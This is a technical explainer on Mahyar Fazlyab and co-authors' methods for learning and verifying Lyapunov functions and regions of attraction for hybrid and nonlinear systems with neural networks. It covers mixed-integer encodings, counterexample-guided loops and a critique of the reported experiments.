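# Mahyar Fazlyab's work on learning Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction with neural networks

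## Stability, regions of attraction and the difficulty neural networks add

A Lyapunov function proves that a dynamical system settles at a resting point. It assigns a number to every state of the system, zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, and that number falls along every trajectory, much as friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum. An engineer who has such a function knows where the system will end up without simulating it. There is a standard recipe for finding one for linear systems, but no general recipe exists for nonlinear systems, where engineers have long relied on ingenuity or heavy numerical optimization. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have also tried learning the function from sampled states and then using a solver to prove that it is valid throughout a region. Mahyar Fazlyab, a control researcher at Johns Hopkins University, has developed several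 methods of this kind with co-authors, and the neural network has a different role in each.

Shaoru Chen of the University of Pennsylvania is first author of the two earlier papers, written with Fazlyab, Manfred Morari, George Pappas and Victor Preciado. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) treats systems that switch between several rules of motion and have a neural network as their controller. Chen presented it on 21 May 2021 at HSCC, a conference on hybrid systems (HSCC, *Program for Friday, May 21st*, 2021). *Learning Region of Attraction for Nonlinear Systems* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2021), for the Conference on Decision and Control later that year, uses a network as a model of the system itself, with a bound on the model's error. In both papers the Lyapunov function is a quadratic form, specified by a single matrix. *Actor-Critic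 Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (Wang and Fazlyab, 2024) later uses a network as the Lyapunov function and trains it alongside a neural controller.

An August 2020 precursor, *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020), lists all five authors at Pennsylvania. By the time of the hybrid-systems paper, Fazlyab had moved to Johns Hopkins, where Jiarui Wang also worked on the 2024 paper.

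### What a Lyapunov function certifies

The equation x⁺ = f(x) describes a system in discrete time, where x is the current state (a list of numbers such as an angle and a speed) and x⁺ is the state one step later. A system under feedback control also has this form once the controller is fixed, and engineers call the combined system the closed loop. An equilibrium is a state that the system never leaves once there. Shifting the coordinates puts the equilibrium at the origin, so f(0) = 0.

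The origin is stable if trajectories that start close to it stay close: for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x₀‖ < δ guarantees ‖xₖ‖ < ε at all later steps k. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, every trajectory that starts close enough converges to it.

A system may converge to its equilibrium only if it starts very close to it. For example, a weak motor can keep a pendulum upright after a tap but not after a shove. It is therefore important in practice to know the size of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. This set cannot generally be computed exactly for nonlinear systems, so the aim is to find an inner estimate, a set that certainly lies inside it. An estimate that is too small leaves out some of the disturbances the system can tolerate, while one that is too large is dangerous because it includes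 states from which the system does not converge to the equilibrium.

To get an estimate, the user picks a bounded set X around the origin, the region of interest, and looks for a continuous function V with two properties:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state in X;
- V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 at every state in X except the origin.

Wang and Fazlyab work in continuous time, where the second condition requires the derivative of V along the system's trajectories to be negative. V is only a candidate Lyapunov function until someone has verified both conditions.

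The two conditions do not guarantee that all of X belongs to the region of attraction, because a trajectory can leave X even while V decreases. For example, let the system be x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂, let X be the square on which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and let V = x₁² + 4x₂². This V satisfies both conditions, yet the corner (1, 1) moves to (1.5, 0.5), outside the square, as V drops from 5 to 3.25. The conditions were checked only inside the square, so if the dynamics are different outside it, the trajectory may never return.

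The remedy is to keep only a sublevel set, the states at which V is at most some value τ, and to choose the largest τ for which the set fits inside X. In the example, τ = 1 and the set is an ellipse that touches the left and right sides of the square and reaches halfway to its top and bottom. V is at most 1 in the ellipse and decreases along the trajectory, so the trajectory never leaves the ellipse. It also cannot stall away from the origin, because outside any small ball around the origin V falls by at least some fixed amount per step, and V can never fall below zero.

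This argument tacitly assumes that one step from X lands where f and V are still defined. Discrete-time trajectories jump, so the August 2020 precursor by Chen and colleagues states this as an explicit condition. The ellipse also covers only about 39 percent of the square, although this system converges from every state in the plane if the same rule holds everywhere. How much of the true region a certificate captures depends heavily on the shape of V.

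### Systems in pieces

A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with abrupt switches. The example in Chen and colleagues' hybrid-systems paper is an inverted pendulum beside an elastic wall. The state consists of the pendulum's angle q and its angular velocity. Away from the wall, gravity adds 0.1q to the velocity at each step of a hundredth of a second. Once q exceeds 0.1, the pendulum presses into the wall and the added term becomes −0.9q + 0.1, because the wall pushes back harder than gravity pulls. At the point of contact, both rules add 0.01.

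This is a piecewise affine system. The state space divides into polyhedral regions, and in region i the next state is Aᵢx + Bᵢu + cᵢ, a linear function of the state x and the control input u, plus a constant. The pendulum has two pieces, which a person could analyze by hand.

A neural controller with ReLU units is piecewise affine, and so is the closed loop it forms with a piecewise affine system. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs max(0, sum), so it is either off, with output zero, or on, passing the sum through unchanged. For each pattern of on and off units, the network is a single affine function. With N units there are up to 2ᴺ patterns. The pendulum's controller had two hidden layers of 20 units, so it had up to about 1.1 trillion patterns. Most of those patterns never occur for any actual state, but the number that do can still grow exponentially with the number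 of units, and finding out which ones occur is itself laborious.

Older methods need that list of pieces. They use linear matrix inequalities, which require a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive or negative definite. For a linear system x⁺ = Ax and a quadratic candidate V = xᵀPx, one step changes V by xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x. So V falls at every nonzero x exactly when AᵀPA − P is negative definite, and standard software quickly finds a suitable P if one exists.

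For a piecewise affine system, the usual extension gives each piece its own quadratic form. The decrease condition then has to compare the form of the piece the state leaves with the form of the piece it lands in. This requires first determining, for every ordered pair of pieces, whether a state in one can reach the other in a single step. Chen and colleagues timed the analysis on a two-state system under model predictive control, which solves a small optimization problem over a short future horizon at every step. The controller had 211 pieces, and therefore 44,521 ordered pairs. The whole analysis took 38.9 seconds, of which solving the matrix inequalities took 0.25 seconds. That runtime is acceptable for this system, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pieces, which may itself grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

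A second weakness, noted in the 2020 precursor, is that the usual method of confining each inequality to its own piece gives only a sufficient condition, so the software can fail to find a valid function even when one exists.

### One binary variable per unit

The way around the inventory is to describe the units and leave the pieces implicit. Suppose the input x of a ReLU unit always lies between −2 and 3. Its output y = max(0, x) is then equivalent to four linear inequalities and one variable t that must be 0 or 1:

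- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ x + 2(1 − t)
- y ≤ 3t

When t = 1, the unit is on. The third inequality becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x forces y = x. Since y ≥ 0, this is possible only when x ≥ 0. The fourth inequality, y ≤ 3, holds anyway.

Setting t = 0 turns the unit off. The fourth inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ x then requires x ≤ 0. The third becomes 0 ≤ x + 2, which the lower bound on x already ensures.

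Together, the two cases reproduce the function exactly. This requires t to be a whole number. If t could be 0.5 at x = 0, y could be anything from 0 to 1. The numbers 2 and 3 come from the bounds on the input, which interval arithmetic or linear programming can supply for every unit in a network.

Forty units thus need forty binary variables, and the pendulum's two modes need two more. The search for a state at which a quadratic candidate does not decrease becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP), an optimization problem with a quadratic objective in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers use branch and bound, which fixes binary variables one at a time and discards groups of on/off patterns that cannot contain the optimum. Tighter input bounds let them discard more. The problem is NP-hard, and the work still grows exponentially in the worst case, but the solver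 does not have to list every piece before it starts.

### Why samples need a verifier

A candidate Lyapunov function V is comparatively easy to learn. One can sample some states, compute where each one goes next, and fit V so that it decreases from each sampled state to the next. But V may not decrease at states outside the sample.

An example system from Abate, Ahmed and colleagues' *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) shows how this happens. In continuous time, x changes at the rate −x + xy and y at the rate −y. The obvious candidate is V = x² + y², which changes at the rate 2x²(y − 1) − 2y². That rate is negative at every nonzero state with y ≤ 1, so no number of samples from that region would reveal a violation, but at (3, 3) it is +18. Spreading the samples more widely would expose this failure, but any finite sample leaves gaps. Penalizing violations during training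 leaves the same gaps. In *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, a tutorial that Fazlyab co-wrote, Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that such a penalty does not by itself make the function satisfy the Lyapunov criterion.

The answer came from software engineering. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, a 2006 paper by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, let programmers leave holes in their code for a machine to fill. One component proposes a filling that works on a few test inputs. Another checks the filling on all permitted inputs and, if it fails, returns an input that breaks it, which the first component adds to its tests. Suppose the task is to find the constant c for which c·x equals x + x. If the only test input is x = 0, any constant passes, so the first component might propose c = 5. The checker then returns x = 1, and only c =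 2 passes both tests.

This is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It works well only if a few inputs are enough to determine the solution. Solar-Lezama (2012) acknowledges in *Program sketching* that this is an empirical hypothesis and that some problems violate it. The hypothesis held up well in practice. For one encryption routine, the method determined more than 1,024 integer constants after trying 600 candidates.

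In control, states take the place of program inputs, and the parameters of V take the place of the holes. A learner proposes a candidate from samples, and a verifier either proves it valid or finds a counterexample, a state at which it fails to decrease. Abate and colleagues ran this loop on the system above, over a disc of radius 100, with a small neural network as V. Their verifier was an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over the real numbers has a solution. It rejected two candidates, each with a new counterexample, and proved the third valid. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, used a similar loop to train a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together.

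The idea is still in use. *PolarNet* (2026) describes learning a controller and its Lyapunov function together as the common scheme in neural Lyapunov control, with several methods relying on a search for counterexamples. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) replaces the exact solver in that search with gradient ascent toward the worst violation. This takes less computation, but failing to find a counterexample this way does not prove that none exists.

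Even with an exact verifier, the basic loop may never stop, and Abate and colleagues say they cannot guarantee in general that it will. Choosing the candidates carefully can help. In *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, Hadi Ravanbakhsh and Sriram Sankaranarayanan (2017) had proved convergence for a loop that searches for control Lyapunov functions, which some available control input can always make decrease. Their loop uses ellipsoids to approximate the set of remaining candidates. Chen and colleagues obtained the same kind of guarantee for hybrid systems with a different cutting-plane method, which always proposes the analytic center of the remaining set.

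## Learning Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems from counterexamples

The method shrinks a set of matrices. Chen and colleagues consider only candidates of the form V(x) = zᵀPz, where P is a symmetric matrix and z is a vector that depends on the state x. In the simplest case, z is x itself and V is an ordinary quadratic form. A candidate of order k also includes the next k states in z, so z contains x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on. For a system with n state variables, P has (k + 1)n rows and columns.

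The predicted states help because a quadratic form can rise for a while even in a stable system. Take x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + x₂, x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ again. From (0, 1), the squared distance to the origin goes from 1 to 1.25, then to 1.06 and 0.58, so it is not a Lyapunov function. But the sum of three successive squared distances is a Lyapunov function. Each step drops the oldest term from the sum and adds the squared distance three steps later, which in this system is always smaller. This sum is a candidate of order 2, with the identity matrix as P.

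If f is piecewise affine, a candidate of order 1 can be a different quadratic function on each piece of f, yet one small matrix specifies it. For a two-state system with 211 pieces, that matrix has 10 free entries, whereas separate 2 × 2 matrices for each piece would have 633 in total. Verification takes more computation, because the optimization problem has to follow the system for k + 1 steps, with a new copy of the binary variables for each step.

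### Learner and verifier

One step changes V by ΔV(x, P) = z(f(x))ᵀPz(f(x)) − z(x)ᵀPz(x). For a fixed x, this is a weighted sum of the entries of P. Requiring V to decrease at x therefore imposes a linear inequality on P, which rules out all matrices on one side of a hyperplane. A valid P must satisfy this inequality at every nonzero state in the region of interest. That gives infinitely many inequalities, but the set of matrices that satisfy them all is still convex. Multiplying a valid P by a positive number leaves it valid, so Chen and colleagues bound the set by requiring the eigenvalues of P to lie between 0 and 1.

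The learner has inequalities only for the sampled states. These allow a larger convex set, which contains every valid P and usually many invalid ones. The learner proposes the analytic center of this larger set, the P that minimizes

−log det P − log det(I − P) − Σ log(−ΔV(x, P)),

where the sum runs over the samples. Each term goes to infinity as P approaches the corresponding boundary, so the minimum lies well inside the set. Finding it is a convex problem, which standard software solves efficiently.

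The verifier fixes P and searches the region of interest for the state that maximizes ΔV. If the maximum is negative, V decreases from every state in that region. Otherwise, the maximizing state is a counterexample, and the learner adds its inequality to the constraints, which excludes the rejected candidate. Because that candidate was in the middle of the set of remaining candidates, the new constraint removes a good part of the set, whereas a cut through a candidate near the edge might remove very little.

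For a bad candidate, the solver can stop before finishing the maximization, because any state at which V fails to decrease is a counterexample. Only the final, valid candidate requires a complete search. This search is harder than an ordinary mixed-integer problem because ΔV is a difference of two quadratic forms and can have several local maxima even when every binary variable is fixed. Chen and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi, which handles this by also splitting the ranges of the continuous variables.

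### One round by hand

Let the region of interest be the square |x₁|, |x₂| ≤ 1 and let k = 0. With no samples yet, the learner's objective has only its two determinant terms, and the minimum is at P = I/2. The first candidate is therefore V = ½(x₁² + x₂²), for which

ΔV = ½(−0.75x₁² + x₁x₂ + 0.25x₂²).

On the square, this is largest at (2/3, 1) and its mirror image (−2/3, −1). The system moves from (2/3, 1) to (4/3, 1/2), and V rises by 0.29, from 0.72 to 1.01.

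The counterexample now becomes a constraint on P. With entries p₁₁, p₁₂ and p₂₂, the change in V at this state is

(16/9 − 4/9)p₁₁ + 2(2/3 − 2/3)p₁₂ + (1/4 − 1)p₂₂.

The middle term vanishes, which leaves the cut (4/3)p₁₁ ≤ (3/4)p₂₂. The matrix I/2 violates it, since 0.67 is more than 0.375. Adding the new logarithm to the objective moves the analytic center to about diag(0.181, 0.735), and the change in V becomes

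ΔV ≈ −0.136x₁² + 0.181x₁x₂ − 0.370x₂².

This is negative at every nonzero state, so the second candidate is valid. Up to scale, it is x₁² + 4.06x₂², almost the same as the x₁² + 4x₂² used earlier for this system.

A diagonal P is valid for this system exactly when p₂₂ > (16/9)p₁₁, and the first cut happens to lie along that boundary. Usually a cut removes only some of the invalid matrices, so the loop needs more rounds.

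### The gap at the origin

ΔV is zero at the origin, so its maximum over the whole region cannot be negative. The verifier therefore leaves out a small box around the origin, in which every coordinate is smaller than some r in absolute value. A negative maximum outside the box proves that every trajectory from the certified sublevel set reaches the box in finitely many steps. To control what trajectories do after that, Chen and colleagues assume that the sublevel set contains the box and all states reachable from it in one step.

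They choose r small enough that the system is linear in the box, x⁺ = Ax. A linear system converges to the origin exactly when all eigenvalues of A have magnitude below 1, which is easy to check. In one example from the August 2020 precursor, Chen and colleagues used r = 0.0172 and found eigenvalues of magnitude 0.54.

However, small eigenvalues do not guarantee that a trajectory stays in the box. In the hand-worked system, both eigenvalues are 0.5, yet one step takes the corner (r, r) out of the box. For k = 0, this is not a problem because V also decreases throughout the box. The verifier checked the boundary of the box, where the system is still linear, and scaling a state from there toward the origin does not change the sign of ΔV (halving the state, for example, divides ΔV by four). The same argument works for higher orders if the next k + 1 steps from the box all follow the linear rule.

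### How many rounds it takes

Suppose the set of valid matrices contains a ball of radius ε in the Frobenius norm. The method then finds a valid P in O(N³/ε²) rounds, where N = (k + 1)n. The proof, which Chen and colleagues take from a general analysis of cutting-plane methods, bounds the minimum of the learner's objective from above and below as cuts accumulate. The center of the ball is at least ε away from every cut, so after i rounds the minimum is at most roughly i·log(1/ε). It is also at least proportional to (i/2)·log(i/N³). The lower bound would exceed the upper bound once i passed about N³/ε², so the loop must have stopped by then.

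The theorem strictly applies to a weaker cut, whose boundary passes through the rejected candidate. In the example, that cut is (4/3)p₁₁ − (3/4)p₂₂ ≤ 0.29, and the next candidate would be about diag(0.24, 0.67), which is also valid.

The bound is of little use for planning a computation, because nobody knows ε before finding the valid matrices. For a barely stable system ε may be tiny, and halving ε quadruples the bound. In the hand-worked example, a ball of radius 0.2 fits, so N³/ε² is about 200, although two candidates were enough. The theorem also bounds the number of rounds, not the running time, and a single round can take exponential time in the worst case.

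If no valid P exists, the theorem does not apply. The learner's inequalities may contradict one another, which proves that no function of order k exists. But the allowed set may also keep shrinking without ever becoming empty.

A proof that order k is impossible does not show that the system is unstable, since a higher order might succeed. In *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, Löfberg (2026) proved that no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a linear system under model predictive control (MPC) is stable, even when the controller looks only one step ahead. For the system x⁺ = 2Ax + u, a controller that minimizes ‖u‖² + ‖x⁺‖² would put the next state at Ax. If each coordinate of the next state must stay between −1 and 1, the controller clips Ax to those limits. Stability was already known to be undecidable for clipped linear systems. Löfberg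 notes that Korda had reached a similar result for ReLU controllers.

Therefore, no general rule can give the largest k a user needs to try. Whether a function of a given order exists is decidable in principle, so a user with such a rule could decide stability by testing every order up to that limit.

*Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems* (Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) limits the search so that the loop cannot run forever. V is the maximum of several linear functions, and the systems run in continuous time with a linear rule in each of several cones. The user decides in advance how elongated the sublevel sets may be and by what margin V must fall. The learner enforces this margin at its samples, but the verifier checks only that V falls. A candidate that falls by the margin at one state also falls at nearby states in the same cone, so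 every new counterexample must be some minimum distance from the earlier ones in that cone. Only finitely many such points fit on a sphere, so the loop always ends, either with a Lyapunov function or with a proof that none exists within the chosen limits.

One of their examples has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Its trajectories circle the origin, moving closer to it in the upper half-plane and slightly away from it in the lower one, where half a turn takes (1, 0) to (−1.03, 0). A quadratic form has the same value at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so it must increase over that half turn. The loop found a polyhedral Lyapunov function after 27 rounds. When the required margin was doubled, the loop proved in 20 rounds that no function met the limits.

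Both steps use linear programs, and Berger and Sankaranarayanan solved test systems with up to nine state variables in at most 207 seconds. But their verifier solves a separate program for every combination of a mode and a linear piece of V, so it needs a list of the modes, which the mixed-integer encoding was meant to make unnecessary.

### Experiments with predictive and neural controllers

Chen and colleagues' method requires a discrete-time system with known equations and a continuous f. The pendulum with an elastic wall qualifies because its two rules of motion agree at the point of contact, but a rigid wall that instantly reversed the pendulum's velocity would make f discontinuous.

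The table lists the runs in the hybrid-systems paper and two from the precursor. Those two runs use a two-state linear system whose controller is a neural network with three layers of 10 neurons.

| System | Order k | Rounds | Seconds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state MPC, piecewise affine encoding | 0 | 4 | 1.7 | No valid function exists |
| Same | 1 | 7 | 28.3 | No valid function exists |
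| Same | 2 | 14 | 4,380 | Valid on the whole domain |
| Two-state MPC, complementarity encoding | 2 | 20 | 369 | Valid on the whole domain |
| Four-state MPC, complementarity encoding | 1 | 9 | 681 | Valid on the whole domain |
| Linear system, neural controller | 0 | 10 | 9.8 | Valid on 0.89 of the reference region |
| Same | 1 | 5 | 51.4 | Valid on all of it |
| Pendulum with wall, neural controller | 0 | 16 | 13.7 | Valid on 0.86 of the reference region |
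| Same | 1 | 11 | 90.9 | Valid on all of it |

The two-state MPC system has 211 pieces, and the matrix-inequality method needed 38.9 seconds for it. The new method was far slower, even with the better of its two encodings. The piecewise affine encoding uses one binary variable for each piece, or 211 per predicted step. The complementarity encoding describes the controller's optimization problem instead and uses 64 binary variables per step, one for each constraint. Each variable indicates whether its constraint holds with equality at the optimum or has no influence on the solution. The search needed more rounds with the complementarity encoding, but an average round took 18 seconds instead of 313.

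Chen and colleagues attribute the slowness partly to their choice of candidates. Their functions are continuous, whereas the matrix-inequality method also allows functions that jump from one piece to the next. To compensate, they had to use k = 2, which enlarged the verifier's problem. The short runs at k = 0 and k = 1 prove that simpler functions of this form cannot work for this system.

The four-state system, which Chen and colleagues generated at random, has 193 pieces. The matrix-inequality method computed the transitions between pieces in 29.9 seconds, but the resulting problem was ill-posed and the solver found no solution. The new method succeeded in 681 seconds. This is an advantage, but it was shown on only one system, and the numerical failure does not rule out a function of the kind the older method seeks. In both MPC examples, trajectories cannot leave the controller's domain,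 so the certificate covers the whole domain rather than only a sublevel set inside it.

The pendulum is the only example in the hybrid-systems paper with a neural controller. Chen and colleagues trained the 40-unit network to imitate an MPC controller at 1,354 states. They then adjusted its final constant to make its output at the origin exactly zero, because otherwise the origin would not be an equilibrium. The reference region is the convex hull of the grid states at which the MPC problem had a solution.

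For k = 0, the largest region of interest that worked was the reference region shrunk to 0.86 of its width, or about 74 percent of its area. For k = 1, the whole reference region worked, but the number of binary variables for the network and the two modes rose from 42 to 84, and the average round took about ten times as long. The fractions in the table refer to the region of interest, and the certified sublevel set inside it is smaller.

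For the linear system in the precursor, Chen and colleagues also certified the entire reference region. They replaced the network's output at each step with the nearest permitted input that kept the next state in the region. Computing this correction is a small convex problem, which the verifier can encode in the same way as an MPC controller. The search took 5 rounds and 64 seconds. The method does not extend to a piecewise affine system such as the pendulum, because the correction would then involve binary variables.

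The closest work to a replication is Samanipour and Poonawala (2024), *Invariant Set Estimation for Piecewise Affine Dynamical Systems*, which uses the four-state MPC example. Their method searches for a barrier function, which proves that trajectories stay in a set but not that they converge. The function is affine on each cell of a partition, so checking the cell's corners is enough, and the search is a linear program. When the search fails, the algorithm splits cells and tries again. It began with 192 cells and finished with 17,689 after 2,886 seconds.

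That time is not comparable with the 681 seconds because Samanipour and Poonawala converted the system to continuous time and limited the state to 4 instead of 5. The input vector they print is also different, and matches the first column of the system matrix. They had earlier used a similar search with cell splitting to find Lyapunov functions in *Automated Stability Analysis of Piecewise Affine Dynamics Using Vertices* (Samanipour and Poonawala, 2023).

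*Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems* (2023) also uses the pendulum, but places it between two elastic walls and uses smaller networks, so its results can't be used to check the earlier ones either. The verification technique was still in use in November 2026, when *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* used MIQPs to check quadratic candidates and two kinds of neural ones.

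## Estimating the region of attraction through a neural network model

The method for hybrid systems requires the system's own rules to be piecewise affine, and those of most nonlinear systems are not. In their paper for the Conference on Decision and Control, Chen and colleagues therefore train a ReLU network to imitate the system. They analyze the network and treat the difference between the two as an unknown but bounded error. The map x⁺ = f(x) becomes a sum of three parts:

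f(x) = Ax + f_NN(x) + w(x).

A is a fixed matrix whose eigenvalues all have magnitude below 1. In the experiments it is the linearization of f at the origin, so the network f_NN only has to learn what the linearization misses. The last term, w(x), is the model error. The method assumes that everywhere in the region of interest X

‖w(x)‖ ≤ γ‖x‖ + δ,

where γ and δ are known constants and ‖·‖ is the maximum norm, the largest absolute value among the coordinates.

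### A function that falls for every allowed error

A robust Lyapunov function must decrease from x to Ax + f_NN(x) + w for every error w that the bound allows at x, even if the true system never produces that error. If the bound holds throughout X, the true next state is always one of these possibilities, so the function also decreases along the true trajectories, and its sublevel sets are inner estimates of the true region of attraction. If the bound fails at some states, the function may increase when a true trajectory passes through one of them.

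The search for P changes little. The verifier now maximizes the change in V over x and w together, so each counterexample is a pair (x, w) of a state and an error. For a fixed pair, the change is still linear in P, and the search is still guaranteed to end after finitely many rounds. A candidate of order k uses the next k states that the network predicts with w set to zero. The verifier computes these predictions twice, once from x and once from the disturbed next state. For k = 2, this takes four copies of the network, whereas an exact model would need three.

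The certificate proves convergence only to a neighborhood of the origin, although the true system may well converge to the origin itself. In the one-dimensional model x⁺ = 0.75x + w with error |w| ≤ δ, for example, if w = δ at every step, the state settles at 4δ, since 0.75(4δ) + δ = 4δ. No Lyapunov function can decrease there, because the state no longer changes. The verifier therefore excludes a small box around the origin, as it did for hybrid systems. Trajectories from the certified sublevel set still reach the box, but after that the certificate only guarantees that they stay in the smallest sublevel set that contains every state reachable from the box in one step.

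### Training a network that is easy to verify

Both experiments use networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, so each copy of the network needs up to 300 binary variables. Verification researchers call a neuron stable if it is on at every state in the region or off at every state, and stable neurons do not need a binary variable.

Chen and colleagues encourage this with ℓ1 regularization, which adds a small multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss. The penalty drives many weights to zero, so the verifier's constraints have fewer terms. Smaller weights also narrow the range of each unit's input, so the whole range is more likely to lie on one side of zero.

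The evidence for the speedup comes from image classifiers. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) tried to prove that small changes to an image of a handwritten digit could not change a network's answer. Adding ℓ1 regularization cut the average solving time from 2,970 seconds to 22 and raised the share of images with a proof from 19 to 82 percent. The ratio of the times exaggerates the speedup, because the time limit was an hour per image without regularization and two minutes with it. The shorter limit makes the rise in successful proofs more impressive.

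### What samples can prove about the error

To find γ and δ, Chen and colleagues measure the model error on a dense grid and choose constants that cover every measurement. This leaves the states between the samples. Suppose every state in X lies within a distance h of some sample, and let L bound the Lipschitz constant of w, the maximum rate at which the error can change. For any state x with nearest sample y,

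‖w(x)‖ ≤ ‖w(y)‖ + Lh ≤ γ‖y‖ + δ + Lh ≤ γ‖x‖ + δ + (L + γ)h.

Increasing δ by (L + γ)h therefore turns a bound that holds at the samples into one that holds everywhere. Chen and colleagues derive this correction but omit it from their examples "for simplicity".

Assuming L = 4 and γ = 0, δ rises from 0.0288 to 0.049 in the two-dimensional example, where h = 0.005. In the three-dimensional example, where h = 0.01, it rises from 0.0165 to 0.057, more than three times the value used.

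An L of 4 is probably too low for the first example. Chen and colleagues' formula for L adds the Lipschitz constants of f and of the model. At the state (0.9, 0), f has a rate of change of about 3.2, and a model that approximates it well should be about as steep, so the sum should exceed 4. The formula is conservative, because two similar functions can both be steep while their difference hardly changes, and the true error may well stay below the sampled bounds. But Chen and colleagues do not prove that it does, so the examples illustrate the method without certifying the original systems.

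A finer grid would reduce the correction, but the number of samples needed rises quickly with the dimension. With L = 4, reducing the correction to a tenth of δ would take about 48 times as many samples in the two-dimensional example and more than 14,000 times as many in the three-dimensional one.

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, do include the correction. They work in continuous time with a neural Lyapunov function. In their example of a unicycle following a path, the Lipschitz constants are at most 45 for the system and 108 for the network. They computed the network's constant with LipSDP, a tool that Fazlyab had helped develop. Although every state and input lies within 0.0001 of a sample, the correction is 0.0153, about twice the largest sampled error of 0.007. V has to fall at a rate of at least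 0.1 to absorb the total. The argument still needs a known Lipschitz constant for the system, even though the system's equations are assumed to be unknown.

### The rational system

The two-dimensional example is

x₁⁺ = x₁ − (x₁ + x₂³)/(1 + x₁²), x₂⁺ = x₂ + (x₁³ − 0.25x₂)/(1 + x₂²).

Chen and colleagues trained the network on 22,500 states from the square where both coordinates lie between −1.5 and 1.5. They then simulated trajectories for 50 steps, took the convex hull of the starting states that converged, and shrank it to 0.9 of its width to get the region of interest. The error grid had 72,306 points. The excluded box extended to 0.05 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second.

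Many pairs (γ, δ) cover the same measurements, and the verifier can impose several at once. With four combined bounds, the method found a robust Lyapunov function of order 1 in 6 rounds and 748 seconds. Its largest sublevel set in the region of interest came close to the region that the simulations suggested. With the single constant bound δ = 0.0288, the search took 17 rounds and 3,162 seconds and gave a similar region. Although a constant bound is a simpler, convex constraint, each round took longer on average, 186 seconds instead of 125.

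The combined bounds are much tighter near the origin. One of them, 0.035‖x‖ + 0.0004, allows an error of only about 0.002 at a distance of 0.05, but with L = 4 the correction would raise this to 0.022. The slower run is therefore more informative about the original system, because its function remains valid for any model error up to 0.0288 at every state. There is still no proof that the model error never exceeds that value.

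If the true bound were 0.049, the excluded box might also be too small. Near the origin, the second coordinate follows the rule 0.75x₂ from the example above, so a constant error of δ can hold it at about 4δ. For δ = 0.0288, this is 0.115, which is well inside the box, but for δ = 0.049 it is almost 0.2, the edge of the box.

### The polynomial system

The three-dimensional example starts from differential equations:

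- ẋ₁ = x₁(x₁² + x₂² − 1) − x₂(x₃² + 1)
- ẋ₂ = x₂(x₁² + x₂² − 1) + x₁(x₃² + 1)
- ẋ₃ = 10x₃(x₃² − 1)

Chen and colleagues converted the differential equations to discrete time with Euler's method, which holds the rate of change constant over each 0.1-second step. They trained the network on 125,000 states and used the constant bound δ = 0.0165. With k = 2, the search ended after one round and took 10 seconds.

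We can infer little about the learner from that speed. The run began without samples, so the first candidate was the default P = I/2. The verifier accepted it, so the learner never used a counterexample to update V.

The result also concerns the discretized system, which behaves differently from the continuous one near the boundary. From (0.98, 0, 0), the continuous system converges to the origin, while the Euler version slowly spirals outward. Here discretization shrinks the region of attraction, which is the safe direction, but in general it could enlarge it.

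The published numbers for this run are hard to reconcile with the definition of a robust Lyapunov function. The discretized system moves from (0.1, 0, 0) to about (0.090, 0.010, 0). An error of 0.010 in each of the first two coordinates, well within the bound of 0.0165, could return the state to (0.1, 0, 0), in which case V would not decrease. This state lies outside the excluded box, which extends only to 0.05, so the verifier should have returned it as a counterexample unless the network moves states toward the origin considerably faster than the system does. A constant error of δ can hold this system's state about 10δ from the origin, so the box would normally have to extend to about 0.165.

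### Proving the error bound

Chen and colleagues left the problem of bounding the model error efficiently to future work. In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) provide a method that covers the domain with boxes instead of a grid of points. In each box, they approximate f by a linear function and bound the remainder with Taylor's theorem. A network verifier then tries to prove that the network differs from f by no more than the permitted error. If it finds a possible violation, the method checks that state against the true f. If the violation is real, the state is a counterexample to the error bound. Otherwise, the linear approximation was too coarse, so the method splits the box in half and tries again.

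This approach proved an error bound of 0.012 in 19 seconds for a two-dimensional jet engine model and a network with three layers of 64 neurons, on the same type of processor as Chen and colleagues used. An older method based on an SMT solver failed to finish within an hour. The largest system had seven input dimensions and took 95 seconds. The approach would suit the rational and polynomial examples, whose equations are known.

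One of their tests shows that a low error on samples can be misleading. A network trained to predict whole trajectories had a mean squared error of only 0.002 on validation data, but the method found starting states from which some predictions were off by more than the tolerance of 0.1. These states lay near a corner of the region, and the method certified the other 99 percent.

If only a fixed set of measurements is available, the Lyapunov condition can account for the uncertainty between them. In *Robustly Learning Regions of Attraction from Fixed Data*, Tacchi, Lian and Jones (2024) assume a known Lipschitz constant M for the system, so the rate of change at a state x differs from the rate measured at a sample by at most M times the distance from x to that sample. Their piecewise affine Lyapunov function has to decrease for every rate consistent with all the samples. The certificate therefore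 covers every system that could have produced the data, provided that M is correct.

### Two approaches from 2026

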